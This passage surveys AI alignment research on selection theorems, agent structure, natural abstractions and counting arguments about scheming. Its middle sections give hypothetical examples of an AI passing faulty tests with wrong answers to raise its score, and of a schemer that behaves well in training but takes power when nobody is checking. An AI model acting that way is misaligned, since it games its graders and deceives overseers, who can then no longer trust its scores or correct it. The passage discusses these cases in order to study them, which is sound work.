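A different challenge comes from networks that predict well without understanding, in the ordinary sense, what they predict. A network might accurately forecast planets' next positions without having learned Newtonian mechanics, so that the forces it calculates between the planets follow no consistent law. Such a network can seem like a direct counterexample to the claim that capable systems must model the world.

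The theorems about goals and changing environments do not apply to the orbit predictor, because it has no goals and makes no decisions with a known regret bound. It also meets Richens and colleagues' definition of a world model, at least for the orbits it predicts well. The definition requires only an approximation of what happens next, which could come from Newton's laws, a very compact method, or from a huge table of past orbits.

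The case would be different if the network also had to make good decisions after someone doubled the sun's mass or moved a planet to a new distance. Richens and Everitt's theorem would then require it to have information about how mass and distance affect motion. A network that had only memorised familiar orbits would fail, and the theorem would again not apply to it because its regret would be too high. A successful network would still not need to represent gravity as a formula, since any encoding from which the causal relations can be recovered satisfies the theorem.

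The orbit predictor is therefore consistent with the theorems, but it counts against the common reading that a capable agent must have the same concepts as a scientist. Wentworth's hope of finding human-like abstractions inside a network depends on that stronger claim. A counterexample to Richens and colleagues' result would be an agent that reliably achieved long and varied goals while its choices implied the wrong transition probabilities, and their proof rules out such an agent.

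## What the results say about goals and dangerous behaviour, 2022–2026

One of the main objections to selection theorems is that their conclusions, even when true, may be too weak to constrain dangerous AI. A proof that an AI has an accurate world model doesn't show what the AI will do with it, because such a model is useful for almost any purpose. A doctor and a poisoner, for example, both need to know which doses are lethal. In 2021, Rohin Shah already expected that no theorem would derive a catastrophe from intelligence alone. Answering the objection requires showing either that capable systems must have a particular internal design, which engineers could then look for, or that selection favours some goals over others.

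### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. By architecture he meant roughly a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will reach the goal. He admitted the question was not well specified, and he mostly doubted that anyone could define the terms so that the claim was true, useful and faithful to its original spirit.

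The obvious objection to the claim is a lookup table that lists what to do in every possible situation. A big enough table could copy any agent's behaviour without containing a model, a goal or a search. Garrabrant did not think this was a direct counterexample, because an agent might be needed to work out the entries. His longer version of the claim allows the agent to be in the program, in the program's history, or in whatever process drew someone's attention to the program. He was willing to count evolution as an architecture of this kind, which would cover insects that always respond to a stimulus in the same way. But an engineer inspecting a trained network wants to know whether it contains an agent now, and learning that there was one somewhere in its past doesn't help much.

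Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) sets out the conjecture that a system very likely contains a world model and a search process if it robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of their possible states. A delivery company does this kind of steering when it gets parcels to the right doors despite storms and strikes. Under the conjecture, the probability that the system has this structure approaches 1 as it gets larger or optimises harder. Thomas Kwa had already offered a prize for proving a version of the conjecture.

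Wentworth explained what he would accept as structure. A search process is a part of the system that takes in a problem or goal and returns a plan or solution, and has no other informative contact with the rest. It does not have to list and check every possible action. A world model is a data structure that represents the world and that the search process can query. The search process and the world model each have a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, leaves nothing more to learn about the inside by looking at the outside. Wentworth allowed for random leaks, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit, as long as they carry almost no information.

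By this standard, the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem get "zero credit", because they show only how a system behaves. Wentworth also ruled out any solution that assumes an environment without hidden state. The 2025 theorem that general agents contain world models would therefore fail both requirements, because an observer reconstructs the world model from the agent's choices, and the agent sees the whole state.

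Wentworth set a higher bar for disproving the conjecture than for proving it. A proof can use any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, while a disproof has to work in all such frameworks. For example, Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide from an arbitrary program's code whether it behaves in some interesting way. Wentworth did not think this counted against the conjecture, because real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. His rule is reasonable for a question that nobody has stated exactly. But it also lets people answer many counterexamples by adding conditions to the conjecture, so the lack of a disproof so far is only weak evidence that the conjecture is true.

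### Bombs, viruses and tangled programs

Readers of Wentworth's post suggested several systems that affect distant things without apparently modelling them.

| System | Effect on the world | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb | Destroys everything in range | The debris could end up in a vast number of arrangements, so this is not a small set of states |
| Virus | Makes people cough wherever it spreads | It fails once people have immunity or vaccines, unless it evolves |
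| Computer with a timed software exploit | Takes over many other computers | A patch stops it, and the person who programmed it had a world model |
| Natural selection | Fills new territory with well-adapted organisms | DNA holds information about the environment, but it is unclear whether this amounts to a model and a plan |

Most of the replies depend on robustness, which Wentworth had meant to include from the start. One reader compared an ordinary thermostat with one that could keep a room warm even if a hostile civilisation were trying to cool it. Only the second would need to anticipate its opponents' actions.

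Another commenter described a program that repeatedly samples some possible models of the world and uses them to improve its plan a little. It eventually reaches the same plan as a program that first models the world and then plans, but it never stores an overall model of the world. Someone reading its code might be unable to tell which parts were modelling and which were planning. If every agent that separates modelling from planning has an equally good counterpart that mixes them, good performance alone cannot imply Wentworth's structure. The mixed program generally needs more computation, however, and the commenter thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate modelling from planning.

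The comments also give an example of how this might happen. A computer sends out simple robots every day, keeps the designs that collected the most of some resource, and sends out more like them. This process has no obvious world model. To speed it up, its designers train a predictor of how each design will perform and search for designs with good predictions. The predictor is a world model and the search is a planner. The commenter suspected, though, that this was just one way to organise information for choosing actions, and one that human engineers happen to favour. The example shows that this structure can arise, but not that evolution or gradient descent would produce it.

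### What a limit on size rules out

Lookup tables also use storage inefficiently. Suppose a system observes a 0 or a 1 at each of 20 steps and has to respond after every one. A table needs an entry for each sequence the system might have seen so far. There are 2 possible sequences after one step, 4 after two and 1,048,576 after twenty, which makes 2,097,150 entries across all 20 steps. If each entry is a choice between two actions, the table takes up about 262 kilobytes. For 50 steps it would take up about 281 terabytes, and for 300 steps it would have about 4 × 10^90 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system with limited storage that keeps performing well over many steps must therefore be using something other than a table.

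In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), Alex Altair, who had led a team of six on the problem at the AI Safety Camp, tried to turn this observation into a theorem. He called anything that turns observations into actions a "policy" and reserved "agent" for a policy with three parts: a world model that it updates as observations arrive, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of its values that ranks those results. His proposal has four steps.

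1. Run every policy in every environment of some varied class.
2. Discard policies whose performance falls too far short of the ideal.
3. Discard policies whose description is too long, which removes the tables.
4. Measure how much agent structure the remaining policies have.

Altair hoped for a formula that would use a network's number of parameters, running time and performance to calculate the least agent structure it could have. Ideally, this minimum would approach full agent structure as the running time grew and the filters got stricter.

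Each filter can go wrong. If the environments are all mazes without loops, a policy that keeps to the left-hand wall always gets out, so the class of environments must be varied enough that simple tricks fail. If the size limit is too tight, no policy performs well, so the limit must allow at least one real agent. Altair also suggested removing tables by testing policies in environments that a given table doesn't cover. He called the proposal "still not a conjecture", mainly because he had not defined most of its terms, including the degree of agent structure.

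A system too small to be a table need not be an agent. In the 20-step example, suppose the right response is always whichever digit has appeared more often so far. The table still needs 2,097,150 entries, but a short program can always respond correctly by keeping a running tally with only 41 possible values, from 20 more zeros to 20 more ones. The program doesn't plan or value anything. A limit on size forces a system to exploit regularities in its task. It would force the system to be an agent only if modelling, planning and evaluating were the shortest way to do the task well, and nobody has proved that they are.

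### What Altair's group has proved

Altair went on to found Dovetail, a small research group that works on the mathematics of agents. One of its early members, Alfred Harwood, worked out the size argument exactly in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025). He counted a program as a table if it stores some representation of every input and output, even a compressed one. Suppose the table has m items, counting both inputs and outputs, and item i appears nᵢ times. The table then takes up at least

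the sum over all distinct items of nᵢ × log₂(m/nᵢ) bits

With four inputs and four outputs, all different, this gives eight items at 3 bits each, or 24 bits. If the four outputs are the same, it gives only 16 bits, because a frequent item can have a shorter code. Harwood therefore advised testers to choose inputs that should produce varied outputs.

His example was a program of one million bits that appends a thousand zeros to its input. If all the inputs and outputs are different, the program cannot be a table once it has answered about 31,500 inputs correctly. By the same formula, ruling out a table in a network with a billion 16-bit parameters would take roughly 275 million correct answers. A computer could check that many if it already had the right answers.

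One reader asked why the difference between computing a function and storing its table matters, since computing is for most purposes just a very good way of compressing the table. Harwood replied that it matters for inputs nobody has tested. A language model can receive more possible sentences than it could store, so a table the size of the model would have to fail on some of them, while a program that computes the answer would not. The reader still thought that which algorithm a program uses nearly always matters more than whether it is a table, and Harwood found this fair. He called his result a "(very weak!) selection theorem". It rules out only one structure, and only if the tester knows the program's length.

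Altair's assessment of the group's first months was similarly modest. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) lists four explanations of existing research and two posts with small original results, produced in about 1,000 hours of paid work. The group wrote no papers because Altair didn't think it had results worth publishing yet. He found that bringing new people up to date took about three months, so the small output is stronger evidence of how slow the work is than of whether the conjecture is true.

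Winter Cross, another researcher in the group, came closer to deriving structure from behaviour. Harwood had assumed a limit on the program's length and tested particular answers, whereas Cross tried to infer something concrete about structure from robust behaviour alone. Cross's *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* treats policies as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states and a rule for moving between them. Cross proved that the automata of policies meeting certain robustness criteria must share a similar feature, and presented the proof as a step towards solving the agent structure problem.

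The group's most developed result extends an existing theorem about world models to agents that may act at random and may see only part of the state (Cifuentes, 2026, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*). Randomness matters because it might let an agent do well without knowing much. In computing, for example, a simple randomised test can check whether a number is prime using facts about remainders, while the corresponding efficient method without randomness relies on deeper algebra.

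In the earlier proof, an observer offers the agent two ways to succeed, only one of which can happen, and infers probabilities from the agent's choice. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin succeeds half the time, whatever the probabilities are. The best possible chance of success is at most 1, so this agent always achieves at least half of it, yet its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Cifuentes therefore requires the agent's regret to be below one half. His limit on the error is also wider than the one for agents that never randomise, as these values for a transition with a probability of 0.5 show.

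| Regret | Depth of goals | Largest error, no randomness | Largest error, randomness allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 101 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 1,001 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | any | shrinks with depth | no guarantee |

Even a randomising agent must have accurate information about its environment if its regret is low. Cifuentes also showed that the agent can be less general. The number of goals of a given depth grows doubly exponentially, like 2^(2^n), which has 309 digits when n = 10. He reached a similar conclusion using only goals that combine two sequences of steps, whose number grows exponentially. This makes the assumption about competence much less demanding, although in a large environment there would still be far too many goals for an observer to test one by one.

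None of these results identifies a planner or a set of values inside a system. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* still calls the central claim a "pre-formal conjecture". It says a disproof would also be welcome, because it would mean that systems can perform reliably in many environments without being agents, and that such systems would probably be less dangerous. The virus in the table above is a reason for caution, because it has no goals or picture of the world and can still kill millions of people. The lack of an agent's structure would remove only the danger that a system makes plans to get around whatever people do to stop it.

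### Predicting an agent from its behaviour

Even a proof that a system has an agent's structure would not show what its goal is. Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger made this point indirectly in a comment on johnswentworth's founding post. He and a co-author had classified an agent's possible goals by what they are about. A cleaning robot, for example, might want the floor to be clean, want its camera to show a clean floor, or just want to keep scrubbing. Their work describes these possibilities in detail but contains no selection theorem, so it gives no reason to expect one kind of goal over another.

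People usually infer goals and beliefs from behaviour. In 2025 Alexis Bellot studied how much behaviour can reveal, together with Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who proved the causal world-model theorem. They assumed that a world model guides an agent's decisions, and derived bounds on what the agent might do in an environment where nobody has observed it. No analysis of the same behaviour could tighten these bounds.

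A standard calculation about missing data shows where this kind of uncertainty comes from. Suppose an AI's model fits the records of a hospital where doctors decide who gets a certain drug. They give it to 60% of patients, and 70% of those recover, so 42% of all patients take the drug and recover. The hospital asks the AI to choose one treatment for everybody. The records don't show how the drug would have affected the other 40% of patients. Giving it to everyone would therefore produce a recovery rate between 42%, if none of them would recover on it, and 82%, if all of them would. The AI's model could predict any rate in that range and still fit the records.

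An AI that wants patients to recover will choose the drug if the only alternative has a known recovery rate of 30%, and the alternative if that rate is 90%. If the rate is 60%, nobody can predict the choice from the AI's fit to the records, and more records of the same kind would not help. The observer would have to see what the AI does when someone changes who gets the drug. Richens and Everitt used this kind of observation to recover an agent's whole causal model in their 2024 theorem.

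The observer in this example knows what the AI wants. If the goal is also uncertain, a single choice has several explanations. An AI that picks the drug may think the drug works well, or may have come to care about using up the hospital's stock. Safety testers face a similar problem when predicting how a system will behave in a situation too dangerous to create, such as one where it could really seize control of something important.

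### Different motives with the same training score

Researchers could also approach the question by asking which goals training selects. In late 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a way to do this, called the behavioural selection model. They think of an AI as containing patterns of thought that compete for influence over its behaviour. A pattern gains influence when it causes behaviour that leads training to reinforce the pattern. They therefore predict an AI's motives by asking which patterns would lead to their own selection.

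Several different motives pass this test. An AI might want reward for its own sake. It might be a schemer, which wants a long-term outcome and behaves well in training because it expects that to give it power later. Or it might have a mix of habits and narrower desires that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour. Selection is working as intended in each case, because it rewards behaviour, which is the same in all three.

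Suppose an AI learns to program on 1,000 tasks, each graded by an automatic test. Ten of the tests are faulty and accept only a wrong answer.

| What the AI wants | 990 tasks with sound tests | 10 tasks with faulty tests | Score | When nobody is checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working code for its users | Writes working code | Writes working code and fails | 990 | Writes working code |
| A high score | Writes working code | Gives the wrong answer and passes | 1,000 | May write anything |
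| Power in the long run | Writes working code | Gives the wrong answer and passes | 1,000 | Takes power if it can |

If all the tests were sound, all three motives would score the same. With ten faulty tests, selection works against the motive the developers wanted. If each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by the share of tasks it passes, then after 500 rounds that motive has less than 1% of its original influence relative to the other two, since 0.99^500 is about 0.007. Yet an AI that wants a high score and one that wants power still score the same.

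Better tests would stop penalising the motive the developers wanted, but they would not favour it. When motives score equally, the outcome depends on which ones the network was likely to develop in the first place. Mallen and Shlegeris included this as a separate factor, a prior over patterns of thought. A theorem that uses only the training objective cannot account for this prior.

### Counting arguments

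The best-known attempt to fill this gap is to count the possible goals. In a 2023 report on scheming, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the argument that only a few goals would make an AI want to do well in training for the right reasons, while almost any long-term goal could give it a reason to fake good behaviour. If many more scheming goals than honest ones lead to high scores, training seems more likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith, who did not think every goal was equally likely, gave more weight to a looser version he called hazy: because so many goals would lead to scheming, people should take the possibility seriously unless they have a reason to think training avoids it.

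Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot learn anything general. For example, a network might be trained on a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for each of the 1,024 strings of ten binary digits. If it has seen the right answers for half of them, about 10^154 different rules fit what it has seen, and only one of those is right about all the rest. Someone counting rules would expect the network to fail on new strings, but networks often learn simple rules of this kind correctly. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting goals provides no evidence about scheming either.

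Hubinger, among others, replied that one should count parameter settings or programs instead of rules. Many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same rule, and simple rules tend to have more settings than complicated ones, so one can still predict that networks can generalise. This is close to how singular learning theory treats broad solutions. The reply removes the contradiction, but the conclusion about scheming now depends on how simple the various goals are.

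To see how sensitive it is, suppose all programs are 40 bits long and equally likely. A goal that takes 20 bits to specify leaves the other 20 free, so 2^20 programs have it. Suppose also that there are 1,000 scheming goals, which take 30 bits each, and one intended goal.

| Bits needed for the intended goal | Programs with the intended goal | Programs with any of the scheming goals | More likely result |
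|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 33,554,432 | 1,024,000 | Intended goal, by 33 to 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,024,000 | About equal |
| 25 | 32,768 | 1,024,000 | Scheming, by 31 to 1 |

Changing the length of a single goal by five bits changes the odds by a factor of 32, and nobody knows how many bits a real network would need to encode human values or anything like them. Gradient descent also doesn't draw programs at random, as its failure on parity problems shows.

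Belrose and Pope also rejected the picture of an AI as a planner with a separate slot for its goal, which training fills with one of many candidates. This part of the dispute depends on the agent structure problem. Counting the values that could fill the slot makes sense if capable systems must represent their values separately, but it may be counting the wrong objects if they can be patchworks of habits. Altair's formalisation was partly a response to informal counting arguments. He thought they were a good way to get at the core of the problem, but that someone would eventually have to replace them with mathematics.

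Cross wrote in a comment that a result on optimisation "does not say anything about the probability of catastrophe". Getting a probability, Cross argued, would require specifying how likely training is to produce each imperfect version of the intended goal, and depending on that choice, catastrophe could be arbitrarily likely. This applies to both sides of the counting dispute. Belrose and Pope have a good case that a count alone proves nothing, but that does not show that scheming is unlikely.

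### Knowing where to look for a goal

A theorem may be useful even if it doesn't identify a system's goal. An inspector who knows that every car navigation system stores its destination somewhere can't tell from that alone where a particular car is going, but can find the stored address and read it. If researchers proved that certain AI systems must contain a search process of the kind Wentworth described, which takes a goal as input and produces a plan, they could look for the place where the goal enters the process.

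Dovetail's *Defining agents* defends the work by arguing that, since agents have world models and values, a method for detecting an agent would probably involve finding where it represents them. This could help researchers who study the inside of networks, and might let engineers give an existing search process a different goal. It would also tell apart the three programmers in the earlier example, who have different goals stored inside them even if their scores are identical.

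I would be a mistake to treat this as something the theorems already provide.

To help researchers find and interpret a network's goal, a theorem would have to give a recognisable sign of where the goal is among billions of parameters, not just prove that it exists. Researchers would also need to understand how the network encodes it. The closest result so far is Nayebi's theorem about memory, which specifies some of the distinctions an agent's memory must preserve. That theorem concerns what an agent knows about its situation, and there is no equivalent for what an agent wants. The objection that the conclusions are too weak is therefore correct about existing theorems, but it does not apply to the kind Wentworth and Altair are looking for.

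### Which safety claims have a theorem behind them

Existing theorems support some claims that matter for safety, under conditions that researchers would have to check for a real system.

| Claim | Supporting result | Main condition or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Most reward functions favour keeping options open | Turner and colleagues; Turner and Tadepalli | Changing the rewards must be able to redirect the trained agent, and "most" is a count, not a probability |
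| An AI that succeeds at long and varied goals has accurate information about its environment | Richens and colleagues; Cifuentes | The environment is finite and has no irreversible events, and the AI may still miss rare ones |
| A program is more than a lookup table | Harwood | Testers know its size and have checked enough answers |
| A capable AI contains a separate goal that people could find | None | This is part of the agent structure problem |
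| A high training score shows that an AI has a safe goal | None | Unsafe goals can earn the same score |
| A capable AI will probably scheme | None | Nobody knows how likely training is to produce each goal |

The second claim also implies a limit on what an AI can do. Richens and colleagues infer that training an agent to succeed at a wide range of tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world it acts in. Real environments are open-ended, hard to predict and only partly recorded in any data, so there may be areas where no agent can reliably carry out long plans. For example, an AI that could reliably steer a country's politics for years would need information about politics that may be impossible to get. This is some reassurance about long-term schemes, but not about harm that takes only a few steps, because an agent that looks just one step ahead can choose perfectly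 well without such a model.

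## Wentworth's later reappraisals and his critics, 2023–2026

By early 2023 Wentworth's programme rested mostly on natural abstractions, and that year other researchers published two long reviews of the mathematics behind them. Both reviews deal with the Telephone Theorem and other early results, because Wentworth and Lorell had not yet published their theory of natural latents, variables that contain exactly what two parts of a system have in common.

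### The review by Chan, Lang and Jenner

In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner split Wentworth's hypothesis into two claims. The first is that many minds learn similar abstractions, and the second is that a particular kind of mathematics describes them, in which an abstraction is information shared by many parts of a system. They wrote out formal proofs of several results he had only sketched, and criticised his work's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

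| Criticism in 2023 | Wentworth's reply | Position by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems describe infinite limits, but people use abstractions in finite situations | He agreed | Natural latents work for finite systems and allow small errors |
| The theorems don't cover how a mind encodes an abstraction | He agreed, and said it was now his main work | He still listed it as a bottleneck |
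| The definitions depend on which variables describe the world | He thought the structure of physics picks out the right ones | The theorem on natural latents takes the division into parts as given |
| Nobody had run a major experiment | He was looking for the right answers first, not for a defensible proof | He and Lorell had tried to build an image editor on the theory, and it did not work well |

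Wentworth also took back his assumption that the constraints in the Telephone Theorem would usually involve only a few quantities, as they do for a gas. He now called this an intuition from physics that was arguably false in general.

Wentworth argued that because physics is local, it makes no sense to use variables that mix distant patches of space. One of the reviewers answered that physicists do this all the time. Suppose three equally heavy particles lie on a line at 1, 2 and 6 metres. A physicist might describe them by their centre of mass, at 3 metres, and their positions relative to it, −2, −1 and +3. If the last particle moves to 9 metres, the centre moves to 4 and the relative positions become −3, −2 and +5, so moving one particle changes every number in the description. A definition that looks for information shared between separate variables can give different answers for the original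 positions and the centre-of-mass description, even though both are correct.

The dispute about experiments is harder to settle. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mostly an empirical claim, yet almost two years after he announced the project there had been no major test. He replied that he had run simple checks on networks trained on handwritten digits and had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was in a form others could assess. For the details he had yet to work out, it is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing. That is a fair reason to put off a decisive experiment, but it left other researchers with little to check. The published evidence the reviewers collected was mixed. Separately trained image networks often learn similar features, but networks trained on certain algebra problems learned different representations even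 when they shared an architecture and saw the data in the same order.

One of the three later wrote that he stood by the criticisms but regretted not making the overall disagreement clearer, since he still found Wentworth's writing far more optimistic than he was. He also had the impression that people now discussed natural abstractions much less. Another reader added that a claim about what all minds learn needs a theory of learning, which would show how much data and computation each abstraction requires. Gradient descent's failure on parity problems illustrates why this matters.

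### Soares's objections

Nate Soares of MIRI wrote a shorter, less systematic review. He had independently arrived at the same hope as Wentworth and had tried to pursue it. The idea was that even a superintelligence would have to describe a gas by its energy, and if "tree" and "window" are even roughly like "energy", an advanced AI should use them too.

Soares doubted that Wentworth's theorems brought this any closer. One of them starts with infinitely many variables. A process repeatedly picks a variable at random, discards its value, and draws a new one from its distribution given all the others. Whatever never changes is the candidate for a natural abstraction. With infinitely many flips of a biased coin, for example, the overall share of heads stays the same after any number of redraws.

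With finitely many flips, repeated redraws gradually erase the information about the coin's bias. Suppose 700 of 1,000 flips are heads and every bias was equally likely beforehand. The expected number of heads falls to 574 after about 500,000 redraws and to 504 after 2 million, when almost all the information about the coin is gone. With ten flips, the first stage of this loss takes only about 55 redraws. Soares pointed out that the world contains only finitely many windows, and he could not get a version of the theorem from Wentworth that behaved well in finite cases.

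Soares also examined a theorem about summaries, which Wentworth called the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Roughly, if a summary stays the same size as data accumulates, yet captures everything the data reveals about some hidden quantity, then the data must follow a distribution from a well-understood family. For coin flips, the number of heads and the number of flips make up such a summary. Wentworth thought one would exist whenever the hidden quantity was simple. Soares objected that the theorem assumes the summary exists, when its existence was what needed explaining.

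A standard example from statistics supports him. When measurement errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces frequent extreme outliers, the centre may be the only unknown number. Even then, no summary of fixed size captures all the information that a long list of measurements contains about the centre. Wentworth accepted that this was a big gap in his theorems and that he had not been paying enough attention to it.

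The third objection concerned Wentworth's older claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. Suppose one deal would cost Alice $1 and give Bob $3, and the next would give Alice $3 and cost Bob $1. Alice refuses the first and Bob refuses the second, though each would have been $2 better off if both had gone through. Wentworth had treated this as normal behaviour for a market. Soares argued that capable traders would accept both deals and compensate each other, or sign a contract before they knew whom each deal would favour. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, and the argument reappears in the contracts that he and Lorell described later that year.

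Soares complained more broadly that Wentworth made confident claims in English that the mathematics only suggested. Wentworth replied that he had definitely underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite systems, but he doubted that this fully explained why they saw the work differently. The later theory of natural latents answers the finite-systems objection well, but it does not show that most everyday concepts are natural latents. Soares suspected that any definition loose enough to include windows would admit many abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which of them it used. He still favoured the research on balance.

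### The image editor

Wentworth's next assessment came in *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024). He wrote that natural latents had basically solved the biggest problem with his mathematics, its inability to handle approximation, so it was time to move from theory to practice. To him this ultimately meant building a product, because users would show him how well the theory worked. In a grant application, he had mentioned products that would test his hypotheses, according to *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*, a dialogue with the person evaluating the application.

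The product was an image editor. Wentworth and Lorell tried to find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network. If these matched human concepts better than the quantities in earlier editors, a user could change a recognisable thing in the picture directly, for example by moving one person's head. They spent three to four months on it, choosing the easiest and crudest method at every step. They thought this might work, though probably not, and that they would learn something useful even if it failed.

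It did not work very well, and they learned very little. Wentworth wrote that both of them now considered the project "a pretty major mistake". The crude methods may help explain why the failure was so uninformative. When an editor like this produces a bad picture, it is unclear whether natural latents don't match human concepts, the network doesn't represent them, or a shortcut in the code fails to find them.

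A reader asked how this fit with the test on an image network that Wentworth had said worked quite well in 2022. He explained that the earlier project, which used a small network trained on handwritten digits, had succeeded about as well as the newer one. In the earlier project he had wanted only to change anything in the image in any natural way, and his standards had risen in the two years since.

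He and Lorell also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. Engineers who simulate a river can't track every small eddy, so they decide which averages matter and write separate programs for large and small scales. A good theory of abstraction might let them find the right averages automatically. Wentworth thought an ideal version would make today's fluid simulators completely obsolete. The project had produced nothing notable by the end of 2024, and any theoretical result would still have had to be made to work in practice.

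### Pictures or text

Both the failed editor and the project that followed it used image generators, although the most capable AI systems of the time were language models. Wentworth considered the field's focus on language models a mistake. He wanted to know which patterns in the physical world a network learns, and text consists of symbols that people have already abstracted from the world. A link inside a language model between the words "human" and "dog" may reflect how people write, not how people and dogs behave. A link in an image generator between the parts of a picture that show a person and a dog is more direct evidence of where dogs tend to be.

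Several researchers disagreed in the comments. One wrote that images are a mess of coloured dots, seen from one angle in one light, whereas text already maps onto concepts people understand. Wentworth answered that the step from dots to "chair" was one of the main things he wanted to explain, and starting from text would skip it. Another commenter wrote that researchers were still working on general questions, such as when networks become modular and how their small-scale algorithms add up to something like thought. This commenter expected the answers to be much the same whatever the network learned from. Wentworth agreed that this described current research, but he thought it was a problem that researchers were studying what goes on inside networks without connecting it to what the networks represent.

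The disagreement affects how much the theory could help with existing AI. When asked whether the gap between theory and practice had been harder to cross than he expected, Wentworth said it had been "pretty on-par". He worried more that findings about today's networks would not apply to future ones. If he is right, a theory that starts from the physical world may last longer. But such a theory is also less closely tied to the systems it is eventually supposed to make safe, and Wentworth had learned almost nothing from its one big test on a network.

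### Lower odds

By the end of 2024 Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a shared way of working. As a result, he lowered his odds of a good outcome, which he had put at better than even in 2021. He had no firm figure, but said the chance was "definitely below 50%".

He now expected to do more of the work himself, with fewer people helping on narrower projects. Few people were available to help. The Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, estimates in *Natural abstractions* that the whole area has the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time researchers, including people with their own theories, such as Sam Eisenstat.

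Earlier in 2024, he and Lorell had estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth thought this was difficult but plausible, because he believed that working with Lorell had already tripled his own output. A further three- to fourfold gain would put him at 9 to 12 times his solo pace. He hoped that regular feedback from experiments would provide it, so the failure of the image editor set them back by more than the lost months.

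Wentworth thought that how much time was left depended on whether the new reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, would lead to AI that could improve itself in a broad range of ways. If they did, he expected this in two to three years, and thought that any good outcome would probably require handing much of alignment research to AI. His median guess was that they would not, which left about ten years. In that case, he also thought another AI winter, a slump in interest and investment, was likely within a year or so, but none came. A reader of his next update asked how his timelines had changed, and suggested a middle case in which progress continues but self-improving AI is still about five years away.

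### Two routes to a theory of abstraction

In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth described natural latents as a major foothold on the core problem, and arguably the only rigorous one so far. He and Lorell had published their paper on translating between different people's latent variables that year, but their main effort had moved to finding the next foothold, and they did not yet know what it would look like.

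They divided the search in two. "Territory-first" work examines the physical world to find out why some summaries suit it. Its main example is a gas, which has a few conserved quantities that any observer, human or alien, has to use. "Mind-first" work would train several kinds of network on images or video and look for regularities in how the networks store what they learn. If researchers knew how networks store patterns in general, they could inspect a trained network to discover which patterns the world contains. Progress on either approach should make the other easier.

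On the territory-first route, natural latents show what information a summary must hold, which leaves at least four problems:

- Format: a temperature could appear as a number, a colour or a word, and the theory doesn't explain why one form would be more natural than another.
- Laws: the theory may identify pressure, volume and temperature as the right variables for a gas, but not the equation that connects them.
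- Detail: someone who knows the temperature still can't generate a realistic small patch of molecules, because the patch has to fit its surroundings, and they don't know how to generate realistic surroundings either.
- Diagrams: circuit plans, flow charts and most other technical drawings consist of boxes joined by lines, and nobody has shown why this should work so widely.

A commenter argued that the diagrams are common because people can't keep track of many interactions at once, and that they reveal little about the world. Methanol, for example, freezes at −98 °C, and no intuitive explanation shows why it doesn't freeze at −96 °C. A diagram of all the interacting molecules would have far too many arrows to read, so textbooks instead describe the simulation program, which can be drawn as boxes and arrows. Another reader replied that rules of thumb might explain why the freezing point isn't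 −108 °C. The commenter's objection matters for the whole programme because a format that suits people's limited attention may not suit an AI that can follow thousands of interactions.

Other critics question the gas example. To get from molecules to thermodynamics, a physicist has to choose which details to blur together and make an extra assumption about the early universe. Different observers might choose differently, so the "natural" summary might depend partly on the observer.

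### Interfaces under selection

Wentworth returned to selection through the mind-first route, but he had little to report on it. He cited *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure* as a rough indication of what he was looking for, and warned that it was not a solid result and probably not the right approach.

The idea starts with two electronic components in a row. Some process like machine-learning training adjusts both until the whole circuit passes on a digital signal, with 0 coming out as 0 and 1 as 1. The argument then has four steps.

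1. At the entrance, at the exit and between the components there is an interface, a rule for which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. The entrance might take anything up to 1.2 volts as 0 and anything from 3.5 to 5 volts as 1. The middle can be strange. It could use very low and very high voltages for 0 and medium ones for 1.
2. Each component must turn every acceptable voltage it receives into an acceptable voltage at the next interface. Otherwise its internal settings are free.
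3. Once the interfaces are fixed, the two components no longer constrain each other. The number of working settings for the circuit is the number for the first component times the number for the second, so the logarithms of the two numbers add.
4. Training will probably end up with interfaces that allow close to the largest possible number of settings. This is an educated guess, based on the same reasoning as for broad optima.

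A simplified circuit shows how this could select an interface. Suppose voltages have ten levels, 0 to 9, and each component is a table giving an output level for every input level. The entrance and exit use levels 0–2 for signal 0 and levels 7–9 for signal 1. The middle interface sets aside the same number of levels for each signal.

| Middle levels for each signal | Working settings, first component | Working settings, second component | Working settings, whole circuit |
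|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 900 million | 9 trillion |
| 2 | 640,000 | 81 million | 52 trillion |
| 3 | 7.3 million | 7.3 million | 53 trillion |
| 4 | 41 million | 656,100 | 27 trillion |
| 5 | 156 million | 59,049 | 9 trillion |

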